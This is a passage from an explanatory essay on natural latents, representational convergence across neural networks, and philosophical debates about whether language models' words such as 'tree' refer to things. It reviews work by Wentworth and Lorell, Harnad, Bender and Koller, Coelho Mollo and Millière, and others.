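The proof depends on a result that Wentworth and Lorell call "Mediator Determines Redund". If $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and another variable $\Lambda'$ can be read off from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. Their intuition is that all the information $X_1$ and $X_2$ share has to go through the mediator. They share the value of $\Lambda'$, so the mediator must contain it.

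A simple case shows why. Suppose $\Lambda'$ can only be "hot" or "cold", and that after you learn $\Lambda$, there is still a probability $p$ that it is "hot". Because $\Lambda$ mediates, the two parts are now independent, so the chance that one of them indicates "hot" and the other "cold" is

$$2p(1-p).$$

But the two parts always agree about $\Lambda'$, so this chance must be zero. That is possible only if $p$ is 0 or 1, so $\Lambda$ already determines the answer.

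The translation theorem follows quickly. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latent variables mediate between the observations, because latent variables are meant to explain how observations are connected. If Alice's latent variable is also redundant, Bob's mediator determines it, which is the guarantee she needs.

To prove that the guarantee requires a natural latent variable, they use the fact that Bob may choose any mediator. He could choose $X_1$ itself, since once you know the left side, looking at it again won't help you predict the right. For the guarantee to cover this choice, Alice's latent variable must be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also choose $X_2$, so hers must be a function of $X_2$ as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition. Under the theorem's assumptions, Alice can therefore guarantee the translation if and only if her latent variable is natural.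 If Bob's is natural too, each variable determines the other.

The theorem also tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. In their example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two answers nearly always match unless the coin is close to fair. On average, knowing the flips in one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the other. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines Carol's answer to within about 0.12 bits.

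### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee is limited because Alice's latent variable would be a function of Bob's even if Bob's were simply a complete record of $X_1$, just as whether a photograph shows a tree is a function of its pixels. We wouldn't say that the photograph has the concept of a tree. The theorem also doesn't limit how hard the translation could be to find or carry out.

Wentworth and Lorell also argue informally that minds will tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains all its information. A mind with limited capacity to store or transmit information would therefore benefit from using it. It is also the largest redundant variable, which makes it useful to a mind that has to work with missing data. The argument is plausible, but they don't prove it.

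A natural latent also doesn't always exist. An exact one requires something on which the observations always agree, and which makes them independent once you know it. The height and girth of a trunk have no exact natural latent, because taller trees tend to be thicker but neither measurement reveals any quantity that would explain the whole connection. Two leaves from the same oak may each be enough to identify the species. But if a drought has yellowed both, you can still learn something about one from the other after you know that they came from an oak, so the species is redundant across the leaves but doesn't mediate between them.

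Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$, which can be difficult. A stand of aspens may have hundreds of trunks growing from one root system. Someone who looks only above the ground would treat each trunk as a separate thing, while someone who studies roots might count them all as one. The theorem doesn't determine which division is right, and it doesn't supply the shared sense of nearness in space and time that Wentworth and Lorell hope to start from.

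*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* sketches how to get from natural latents to everyday nouns. A teacup keeps its shape as it moves, so you can work out its shape from its state at any one moment. If it moves unpredictably for long enough, its shape is also the only thing about its earlier state that helps to predict its later one. The shape should therefore be a natural latent across time. A noun such as "teacup" would then refer to a cluster of similar shapes, and a verb such as "fall" to a cluster of similar movements. A tree grows and sways, so this would work for trees over a few days at most. The sketch also leaves open which features of a shape to compare.

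### A test with iris flowers

The same post reports a small test on real data, a well-known set of measurements of about 150 iris flowers. The measurements are the length and width of each flower's petals and sepals (the leaf-like parts around the petals). Lorell ran a standard clustering program on them twice, with different random starting points. The program sorts the flowers into groups without being given their species. One run stood in for Alice and the other for Bob.

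The uncertainty about a flower's label was 1.570 bits in the first run and 1.571 in the second, close to the $\log_2 3$, or about 1.585 bits, that three equally common groups would give. Knowing a flower's label in one run would have left no uncertainty about its label in the other if the two groupings had been identical, and all 1.57 bits if they had been unrelated. It left 0.222 bits, about 14% of the total.

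Wentworth and Lorell also measured how close the labels came to being redundant. They left out one measurement at a time and calculated how much information about the label was lost.

| Measurement left out | Loss in first run (bits) | Loss in second run (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Sepal width | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Petal length | 0.048 | 0.031 |
| Petal width | 0.089 | 0.177 |

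The losses add up to 0.168 bits for the first run and 0.246 for the second. Even with all four measurements, 0.099 bits of uncertainty about the label remained in each run. From these figures, the theory gives an upper limit on how much uncertainty about one run's label should remain once the other's is known. The limit is 0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits for the first run's label and 0.444 bits for the second's. The actual uncertainty is 0.222 bits, which is below both limits.

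The theory doesn't strictly apply here, though, because it requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about new flowers, and the two runs made different ones. Wentworth and Lorell say they don't yet know how to allow for this difference, so their limits ignore it. The mediation condition also held only because the program assumes the four measurements are independent within each group, but in real irises, longer petals tend to be wider.

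The test was easy because Alice and Bob were the same program with the same data and the same four measurements. A person who compared the irises by colour or DNA might have grouped them differently.

The assumption of equal predictions is hard for people to meet too. A reader of the post objected that two people in the same room see everything from different angles, so they aren't predicting the same sights. Both could build a world model that describes the room from no particular viewpoint. But people may do this partly because they need to talk to each other, and a mind that never had to communicate might not. Wentworth replied that he hadn't considered this before.

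### Do neural networks converge?

Researchers can look inside neural networks to check whether different learners come to represent things in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and his colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) explains it, networks will come to share a representation of the world as they get larger and learn from more data, whether they learn from text, images or sound. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the underlying idea that images and text are both projections of one reality. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists some proposed causes. For example, training may favour simple representations, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one.

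Huh and his colleagues' most striking evidence was that more capable language models matched vision networks more closely. Suppose you have captioned pictures of an oak, a pine, a bus and a lorry. To compare the two kinds of system, you give the pictures to a vision network and the captions to a language model, then check which items each represents most similarly. If the oak's nearest neighbour is the pine in both systems, they match on the oak. The score is the share of nearest neighbours the two systems have in common.

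This test is too easy with only four pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* argues that the original tests used small, sparse sets of pictures, which can miss differences between the models. In one example, the vision network was shown a car and picked out another car in the same pose, while the language model picked out a caption about the same make of car, whatever its pose. Similarly, a vision network might match a leaning pine with a leaning birch, while a language model might match it with an upright pine. The paper also found that the trend levels off for recent language models, and that richer captions didn't close the gap.

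Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continues for newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. But they also found that a vision network and a language model agree much less than two networks that learned from the same kind of data. Both papers report a large gap, but they differ on whether it is still narrowing.

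### Agreement that training did not produce

Some of the similarity has nothing to do with what the networks learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion adjustable values, using a common similarity score called CKA. Trained models scored 0.612 on average, lower than the 0.864 for untrained models, whose values were still random. Networks with the same design evidently process inputs in similar ways before they have learned anything. The trained models were also most alike in how they represented the input, and on the hard problems they tended to get wrong.

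This makes the raw score hard to interpret, because a high score for random networks can reflect their design while a lower score for trained networks reflects learning. Training may still have taught the networks something in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that deeper or wider networks can get higher scores just because of their size. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that the items no longer matched, measured how much similarity still appeared, and used that as the baseline.

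After the correction, most of the apparent similarity in the overall arrangement of things disappeared. Networks trained on different kinds of data still placed the same things close together, but not equally close. In the example with four pictures, both systems would put the pine next to the oak, but one might represent the two as nearly identical and the other as only slightly alike.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found something similar in 204 pairs of networks. When it counted only matches that were also roughly equal in degree, about 84% of the agreement remained under one setting. As it required closer matches, the agreement fell substantially and the advantage of larger vision networks faded.

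Agreement among vision networks is also far from complete. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compared networks by how similar they rated 1,854 images of objects to one another. The correlations between networks were typically between 0.2 and 0.5, but became much higher after the researchers adjusted each network to match people's choices of the odd one out among such images. Part of the agreement between networks may therefore come from people. Learning how people use the word "tree" also helps a language model predict what people will write, so two language models could agree because each had learned the same human habit. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision networks and language models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments. Learned human habits could explain this as well as a common reality could.

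*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) found that groups of networks could perform equally well while differing in how similar their members were to each other. This is also a reason for caution about the theory of natural latents. Equal performance is a looser requirement than making the same predictions, but it is usually what people can check.

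### Translating between networks

A harder test is to translate one network's vectors into another's. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to do this with text embeddings, the vectors that a network produces for whole passages of text. They never showed the system a passage that both networks had processed. This is like aligning two unlabelled maps by their coastlines, and it would be impossible if the two networks arranged passages in unrelated ways.

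The translated vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the real ones, even when the networks had different designs and training data. Jha and colleagues note that this is a security risk, because someone who stole a database of vectors could learn a lot about the original documents. The similarity is strong evidence of shared structure, but all the networks had learned from text, which is when one would most expect them to agree.

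The evidence on translating between text and images is mixed. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) calculated a vector for each word, representing the change inside a network that would most increase its tendency to produce that word. These vectors formed similar patterns in vision networks and language models, and a single rotation fitted on some of the words approximately matched one pattern to the other. The researchers then took a word's vector from a language model that had never processed an image, rotated it, and added it to an image-describing system's internal representation of part of an image. The system then described that part differently. If this works for "tree", a representation learned from text alone can serve as a visual representation of a tree.

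On the other hand, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, report that no linear transformation, including a rotation, can align existing vision and language representations. They trace the mismatch to the data, so they don't expect larger networks to remove it. They also found that systems with better-aligned parts made fewer mistakes on tasks that people find simple.

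The two results may be compatible. The rotation was only approximate, and it matched what makes networks produce single words. A picture of a tree contains much more than the word "tree" does, such as the angle of every branch. Different networks could share a rough concept of a tree even if there is no way to translate everything one of them represents about a particular tree.

### Concepts that depend on being human

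Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain learns, agreed in a comment on the 2024 post that concepts come before words. But he thought that the only good general description of human concepts might be "whatever a human brain's learning algorithm produces".

One of his examples is "behind", which implies someone looking from a particular place. Another is "contaminate", which implies someone with preferences, since we say that mud contaminates drinking water but not that water contaminates mud. "Salient" implies a mind that can pay attention to some things more than others. Visual words such as "jagged" may depend on how the brain's visual system is built. A listener has to see the same analogy as the speaker to understand "butterfingers" or "climbing the corporate ladder".

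Wentworth agreed that words with built-in values, and words that depend on analogies, are probably specific to minds like ours. He was less convinced about "jagged" and "behind", because researchers have found edge and texture detectors in artificial networks too. He called the list some of the most useful criticism he had received in four years of work on the subject.

Different minds are probably more likely to share the concept "tree" than the concept "weed". A weed is a plant that grows where somebody doesn't want it, so an alien would have to understand gardeners before it could reliably identify one. What counts as a tree can also depend on people's purposes. For example, whether a tall hawthorn in a hedge counts as a tree may depend on whether the speaker plans to cut it.

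### Agreeing about oaks and disagreeing about rare cases

Two minds could agree about every tree they had seen and still disagree sharply about the next unusual one. Jessica Taylor raised this possibility in a debate with another AI researcher, Richard Loosemore, using the example of the difference between giving people a choice and forcing them to do something. An AI system might make this distinction as people do in nearly every situation, but misclassify psychological manipulation.

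Loosemore illustrated the worry with an invented language. A visitor learns a verb that seems to mean "cook", because speakers use it for rice, bread, meat and tea. Then the visitor finds that speakers also use it for writing your initials on a tree and for smashing someone's head with a rock, and they insist it is the same concept each time.

He thought that this couldn't happen to the kind of AI system he favoured. In such a system, a concept consists of many weak constraints linking it to other concepts, none of which matters much alone. He compared the constraints to the molecules of a gas, where a small enough group has almost no effect on the whole. For example, manipulation involves deceiving people on purpose, deception is linked to harm, and harm is linked to being unfriendly, so the system would group manipulation with force without being told to. He thought different systems of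 this kind would also tend to converge on the same concepts.

Taylor replied that for such a concept to fail, many of its constraints would have to go wrong together, and that this is unlikely only if their errors are independent. She doubted that they would be. The difference is large. Suppose that nine features vote on whether something is a tree, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least five of the nine are wrong is

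$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{\,9-k} \approx 0.0009,$$

or about 1 in 1,100. If all nine go wrong on the same occasions, it is 1 in 10. An artificial Christmas tree is a case where they would. Its colour, outline, branches and needles are all misleading at once, because somebody made it to look like a tree.

Loosemore answered that the constraints in such systems are extremely independent, but he also said nobody could prove mathematically that the systems would behave correctly. His confidence came from how well they worked in practice. That is relevant evidence, but it comes mostly from ordinary cases, and Taylor was worried about unusual ones.

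More recent experiments suggest that unfamiliar cases are different. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tested image networks that had learned a fixed list of categories. Pictures of cats, dogs and cars each produced a stable pattern of activity. Pictures of rangoli (a South Asian art form with geometric and floral patterns) and pictures taken through a microscope did not, because neither was on the list. The networks assigned them to many unrelated categories, even though people can easily see that all the rangoli belong together.

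*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) examined networks that scientists use to model matter. Training data affected how the networks represented familiar inputs more than their design did, but design mattered more for unfamiliar inputs. Two systems trained on the same data could therefore agree about ordinary cases and disagree about unusual ones because they were built differently. The weaker networks represented familiar inputs in different ways, but their representations of unfamiliar inputs were nearly identical and lacked much of the same information. So agreement about an unusual case doesn't guarantee that either system is right.

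Taylor suggested building confidence in a system's concepts by putting it through a series of changes in context and seeing whether they keep working. If it has handled bare trees, fallen trees and painted trees, it has a better chance with the next unexpected case. She thought it was worth trying this and also preparing for the possibility that it wouldn't work.

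## Do the words of language models refer to anything?

Suppose a chatbot writes "There is a tree outside." It may have no way to tell whether the sentence is true, but that doesn't show that its word "tree" fails to refer to trees. A prisoner in a windowless cell who says the same thing may also be guessing, but her word still refers to trees. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether the chatbot's word has the same connection to trees as hers. If it does, that would not imply that the chatbot understands anything or is conscious.

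### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. They imagined two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands who exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never learned English or seen anything on land, but it becomes very good at predicting how one castaway will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts sending the replies itself.

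In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, a castaway who only wants small talk may not notice that an octopus is answering her messages. But one day she describes how to build a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. Later a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would fail at both requests, because it doesn't know what "coconut" or "stick" refers to and can't work out what anyone could do with one.

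Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually concerns things outside language. A system trained only on text encounters only the expressions, so they conclude that it can't learn the relation, however much text it processes. This argument doesn't depend on their octopus thought experiment.

The prediction about the catapult now looks wrong. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, notes that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. In its version of the story, the castaways might therefore never notice the switch. The story then supports only the intuition that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own.

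The best objection to the argument itself is that patterns in text partly reflect what the text is about. People tend to report events in the order they happened, as Caesar did with "I came, I saw, I conquered." If coconuts fall during storms, the castaways' messages about coconuts will tend to follow messages about storms, so the octopus will have learned something about the islands without knowing it. This is not enough for reference, because Putnam's shuffle shows that a pattern among words can fit many different sets of things. Anyone who thinks the octopus's words refer to coconuts has to add that coconuts helped to cause the pattern, and explain why that matters.

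### Learning by climbing and learning by definition

Harnad argued in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025) that a word can be grounded directly or indirectly. Direct grounding comes from trial and error, as when a child learns which plants will hold her weight by trying to climb them. Looking at the plants is not enough, because she has to learn what to do with each kind. Indirect grounding comes from descriptions. Someone who has already grounded "horse" and "stripes" can ground "zebra" by being told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. Studies of dictionaries suggest that a person who had directly grounded as few as 1,000 words could, in principle, learn all the others from definitions.

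A language model trained only on text has never learned anything by acting, so it has not directly grounded even one of those thousand words. It can't ground words through descriptions either, because the words in the descriptions would already have to be grounded. Harnad concludes that none of its words is grounded and that only a robot could acquire grounding. The robot's abilities with words and things would have to be indistinguishable from an ordinary person's.

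He accepts that an ungrounded language model can still teach people. Someone who has never heard of a larch can ask a chatbot to describe one and then recognise a larch on a walk. This requires her, but not the chatbot, to have grounded the words in the description.

Putnam could refer to elms even though he couldn't tell them from beeches. This is a problem for Harnad's first premise, because a speaker can apparently refer to something without having grounded the word in either of Harnad's ways. Harnad could reply that Putnam had grounded "tree" and many other words, and that a speaker can borrow some words from her community only if she has grounded enough others herself. That is reasonable, but he would need to explain why a speaker can't borrow all her words.

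### Two gardens

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, also stress how much language models depend on people. They compare two ways of answering a question. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or she can prompt a language model and interpret its output. Let $h$ be her situation, including what she knows and what she wants to find out. $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is the set of propositions that an ideal reader could draw from the texts, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is the set that the user draws from the output. The output is free of hallucinations if

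$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h).$$

A hallucination in this sense is a claim that the texts don't support, so it could be true by luck. A false claim isn't a hallucination if the texts contain the same mistake.

Suppose Anna and Ben each have an accurate plan of their own garden. Anna's shows an oak and Ben's shows only grass. Both ask a language model that has neither plan, "Is there a tree outside?" The only propositions that are safe to give in reply to this prompt are those that both plans, or other reliable texts, would support:

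$$P_{\text{human}}(\text{Anna}) \cap P_{\text{human}}(\text{Ben}).$$

"Some gardens have trees" is in this set, but "There is a tree outside" is not. The prompt lacks the information needed to distinguish the two situations.

Anna could also look out of the window. Floridi and colleagues represent this by a direct connection between people and the world, a connection that language models lack. They infer that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by exploiting text that people have already given meaning. Harnad thinks "circumvent" is too kind and calls it cheating, because the language model answers from an enormous collection of other people's notes.

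Everyone agrees that language models depend on people in this way, but it is less clear that this prevents their words from referring. The mathematics doesn't show that it does, because Floridi and colleagues define the step from output to propositions as the user's interpretation, which leaves no place in the diagram for any meaning the output might have by itself. People also depend on each other. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out, but their words still refer to it.

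### Words that come with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the computational linguist Tal Linzen used this kind of dependence to argue *for* reference. They begin from externalism, and one of their examples is the name of the Italian mathematician Peano. Someone who picked up the name in conversation and has only one belief about Peano, a false one, can still talk about him, because her use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who knew him.

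Mandelkern and Linzen cautiously conclude that language models' words may well refer. They argue that a word's reference comes from its history of use in a community, and that the words in a model's training text have such a history. If the model belongs to that community in the relevant sense, its "Peano" refers to Peano, regardless of what it has learned about him. By the same reasoning, the octopus's "coconut" could refer to coconuts even though the octopus has no idea what they are, because it copied the word from people who had handled them.

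The weak point in this argument is whether a language model belongs to the community of speakers. In Kripke's account of names, a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, her word refers to the aardvark. A language model may have no intentions at all. A photocopier's copies get their meaning from whoever wrote the original, but a language model often produces sentences that nobody has written before, and these have no original author to give them meaning.

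Mandelkern and Linzen's supporters could drop the requirement and say that using a word as the community does is enough for reference. Training pushes a language model to use words this way, but this standard makes it hard to exclude a parrot that says "tree" whenever it hears "leaf".

Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy, who study language and the brain, replied in *On the Referential Capacity of Language Models* (2024). As internalists, they hold that meaning depends mainly on what is in the speaker's mind. They accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, such as proper names, but warn against extending it to language in general.

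The sentence "There is a tree outside" shows why the extension is difficult. The use of "Peano" traces back to one man, but people apply "tree" to oaks, family trees and diagrams of sentences, and which of these a speaker means depends partly on what she has in mind. "Outside" refers to different places depending on where the speaker is. The history of these words doesn't determine what a speaker is talking about on a given occasion.

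Putnam's elms and beeches are a difficulty for internalists too, because his words "elm" and "beech" referred to different trees even though he had the same concept of both. Those who follow Chomsky can say that words never refer to anything, and that people refer to things *by using* words. On that view, the word "tree" doesn't refer to anything, whether a person or a language model produces it. The question would then be whether a language model ever uses a word to talk about something.

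### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière first circulated their paper in 2023 and published the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* in February 2026. They think that people confuse five things called grounding:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to what it is about, as with the word "tree" and trees.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perceptions and movements, such as how a tree looks and how it feels to climb one.
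- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "tree" to "leaf" and "plant".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, for example by agreeing whether a log counts as a tree.
- Epistemic grounding connects a word to stored information, such as a database of tree species.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the grounding problem. Sensorimotor grounding, which Harnad proposed in 1990, can connect "tree" to a mental image of a tree, but something must then make the image an image of trees. Similarly, if the word is connected to a database entry, something must make that entry about trees. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for logical words. The meaning of "and" may consist entirely of the inferences people draw with it, in which case a language model could learn all of it from text.

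This objection works better against Harnad's 1990 proposal than against his recent one. When the child tries to climb a sunflower, her correction comes from the sunflower itself, not from another representation. Correction is also central to Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, but they disagree with Harnad about whether it must come through the learner's own actions.

### Information and function

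Their theory belongs to teleosemantics, the view that a state represents what evolution or training selected it to carry information about. The theory sets two conditions for referential grounding.

On one account, a state refers to a thing if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. But information alone is too common to explain reference. A fallen leaf carries information about the tree, the wind and the season without representing any of them. Information alone also leaves no room for error. When a machine at a concert produces smoke without a fire, the smoke doesn't misrepresent anything.

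The other condition is that the state has the *function* of carrying that information, which it gets from its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because hearts pumped blood in their ancestors, so the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise. Similarly, evolution preserved certain brain cells because they respond to edges in what an animal sees. When an optical illusion makes such a cell respond to an edge that isn't there, the cell misrepresents the scene. The cell's history gives it a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

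Suppose a bird has a brain state that usually occurs when it sees a tree, but occasionally when it sees a lamp post in fog. If the state represents whatever it carries information about, it might represent "tree or lamp post in fog", and it would never be wrong. But if birds have this state because it led their ancestors to trees, it represents trees, and the lamp post causes an error.

### Can training on text supply the function?

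Language models plausibly meet the information condition, since trees affect what people write and the models are trained on that writing. This connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium.

The function condition is harder to meet. In pre-training, a prediction succeeds if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. If the text falsely claims that larches keep their needles all winter, predicting that claim counts as a success.

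Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training, in which people's ratings can make accurate answers about larches more probable. On their account, this training strengthens some internal states because they carry information about larches, which gives those states the function of carrying it. If these states later contribute to a false answer, they misrepresent larches. The words these states help produce also refer to larches, even if the language model is sometimes wrong about them.

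*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* challenges this argument on its own terms, arguing that pre-training produces states that represent which words occur together, and that later training redirects them towards what people believe. The difference matters when people are wrong. If all the raters thought that every conifer was evergreen, training would strengthen the states behind the false answer that larches are evergreen, just as it would have strengthened those behind the true answer if the raters had known it. Training therefore seems to select for agreement with the raters. The paper adds that a system could still be competent at tasks that concern the world.

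One reply is that parents make mistakes as well. A father who thinks larches are evergreen may correct his daughter when she says otherwise, and nobody concludes that her word "larch" is about his beliefs. But she can look at a larch in December and see that it is bare. A language model that learns only from text and ratings can't, so the objection is more serious for the model. In some areas, developers can avoid relying on raters' beliefs, for example by running a program the model has written to see whether it works, but this does little to correct mistakes about trees.

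Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training could be enough for words to refer in some domains. People can describe the same event in many ways, such as "The oak fell on the shed" and "The shed collapsed under the oak." If there are 100 such events and 50 ways to word each, a language model could memorise 5,000 sentences, or store the 100 events and 50 patterns of wording separately. The second method takes much less capacity, so training should favour states that track the events. They think this is most plausible for records of board games, where fixed rules determine which moves can come next, since ordinary text is much less regular.

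### Two identical language models

In *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024), the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod found it odd that a relatively small part of training should decide whether a language model's words mean anything, since pre-training is mostly what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressive abilities and meaning are separate matters, because many simple animals have internal states that are about something, and a complex machine might produce impressive text without having any such states.

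Their theory has a strange consequence. Suppose one language model goes through all of training and another only through pre-training, but by coincidence they end up with exactly the same internal values. They would answer every question about larches in the same way. Yet any states that owe their reference to the later training would refer to larches only in the first model. If a third model got the same values by chance, with no training at all, none of its states would refer to anything.

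Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this consequence and add that even a little further training could begin to give the untrained system's states a function. Someone who expects reference to affect what a system can do will count the consequence against teleosemantics. Externalists have less reason to object, because they already think that Putnam and his duplicate on Twin Earth refer to different things.

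A more practical worry is that teleosemantics could be right about language models without showing that their word "tree" refers to *trees*. Quine asked whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, and the same puzzle applies to a language model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider worries of this kind misguided, because they treat teleosemantics as a scientific theory meant to explain what systems do. But in their summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they take seriously the less philosophical worry that, because language models learn so differently from people, their states may track features of the world that match no human concept.

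A reader of the summary, Wojciech Kryszak, compared language models to PID controllers, which can keep an oven at a steady temperature. Engineers choose a controller's settings because they guide successful behaviour, so he asked how the two differ. A supporter of teleosemantics could accept the comparison and say that the controller has a state that is about temperature. Reference would then be a smaller achievement than it sounds, which fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that reference doesn't require a mind.

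### Meaning from a place in a network

In *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill argue that language models can capture part of what words mean, but they don't claim that the models' words refer to anything. They hold that much of a concept's meaning comes from its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. "Unicorn" and "dragon", for example, both refer to nothing, but people infer different things from them. On this view, a language model has captured an important part of what words mean if the relations among its internal states resemble those among human concepts. Piantadosi and Hill say that researchers can find out whether they do only by examining those states, not from the model's design or the fact that it learned to predict text.

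Conceptual roles can't replace reference, though, because Putnam and his Twin Earth duplicate have concepts that play the same role but refer to different trees. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because their conclusion is about another part of meaning and could be right even if a language model's "tree" doesn't refer to anything.

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard thinks the relations between words can help determine what the words refer to. Part of his case comes from experiments on translation. Researchers have trained one set of word vectors on English text and another on text in a different language, then looked for a rotation that aligns the two. With French, for example, this can put "tree" beside "arbre" without a dictionary or any translated sentences. The method works less well when the languages are very different.

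Søgaard argues that word vectors and image vectors could be arranged in similar ways. If "tree" has roughly the same position among word vectors as pictures of trees have among image vectors, the two arrangements alone would be enough to work out which pictures go with the word. Bender and Koller had argued that a hypothetical system with plenty of text and a separate collection of unlabelled photographs could not connect the two.

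Experiments comparing vision networks with language models have given mixed results, so it is unclear how far Søgaard's premise holds. Even a perfect match between the two might not be enough for reference, just as resemblance was not enough in Putnam's story of the Martian and the blob of paint.

Unlike the paint, a language model's vectors are arranged as they are partly because trees affected what people wrote. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), Søgaard relies on both the internal arrangement and these outside causes. He classifies views by whether they attribute meaning to language models or only to chatbots trained on feedback, by the kind of meaning, and by what produces it. Of the 16 possible combinations, he found people arguing for five. He defends another, on which the words of both sorts of system have conceptual roles and reference. The outside causes help distinguish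 a language model from the blob of paint, but they won't persuade Harnad, who thinks causes that pass through other people's text are the wrong kind.

### Adding a camera or a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a language model's words to refer to things. Neither is necessary if training on text can meet both conditions. To show that neither is sufficient, they look at how particular systems learn.

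CLIP is a neural network that learns to match pictures with captions. Because its training rewards correct matches, Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states acquire the function of tracking anything beyond what helps with matching. This seems stricter than their treatment of raters. Captions, like raters' judgments, are usually accurate, and if selection through raters' judgments can give a state the function of tracking trees, it is not obvious why selection through captions can't. They would presumably answer that only the raters apply a standard of truth.

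Many chatbots that accept images combine a vision network with a language model whose internal values stay fixed. On this theory, the pictures don't give their word "tree" any reference it didn't already have. The same goes for SayCan, a robot system that uses a language model to break instructions into simple steps. Its developers did not retrain the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's failures would not change the model's states.

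RT-2, a later system, learned to turn images and instructions into movements. Its training favoured internal states that helped the robot succeed, so those states may have gained a function that text alone did not give them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same of newer robot systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. A body can therefore strengthen a system's connection to trees if training on the body's actions changes the system's internal states.

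### "There is a tree outside"

Suppose three systems produce this sentence. One has only text, one has a photograph taken from a window, and one controls a robot in a garden. The table shows what each position implies about whether "tree" refers to trees. Most of these writers have not discussed all three systems, so some entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | Text only | Given a photograph | Controlling a robot |
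|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | No | Possibly, if it learned from pictures paired with text | Possibly |
| Harnad | No | No, because it can't act | Only if it can deal with things as a person can |
| Floridi and colleagues | No, it relies on people's grounding | Probably the same | Unclear |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Yes, if it belongs to the community | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
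| Baggio and Murphy | Doubtful, because "tree" is not a name | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Yes, if training rewarded accuracy | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, especially if it learned from its actions |
| Piantadosi and Hill | It can have meaning without reference | The same | The same |
| Søgaard | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even if "tree" refers to trees, "outside" raises another difficulty, because it has to mean outside some particular place. The prisoner means outside her cell. A language model with only text has no location, so its sentence makes no definite claim unless the user has mentioned a place.

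When the chatbot describes the photograph, a particular tree helps to produce the sentence. Light from the tree reached the camera, and if a lamp post had stood there instead, the output would probably have been different. But the photograph may be ten years old, and the chatbot can't look again to see whether the tree is still there.

A robot could drive up to the tree and discover that it was a painted board. But if the robot's camera, its language model and the program that moves its wheels are separate parts, it is unclear which of them refers to the tree, or whether only the whole robot does. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same problem for language models that use tools and external memory, and suggest that different parts of such a system may acquire their content in different ways.

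## What do experiments show about language models' connection to the world?

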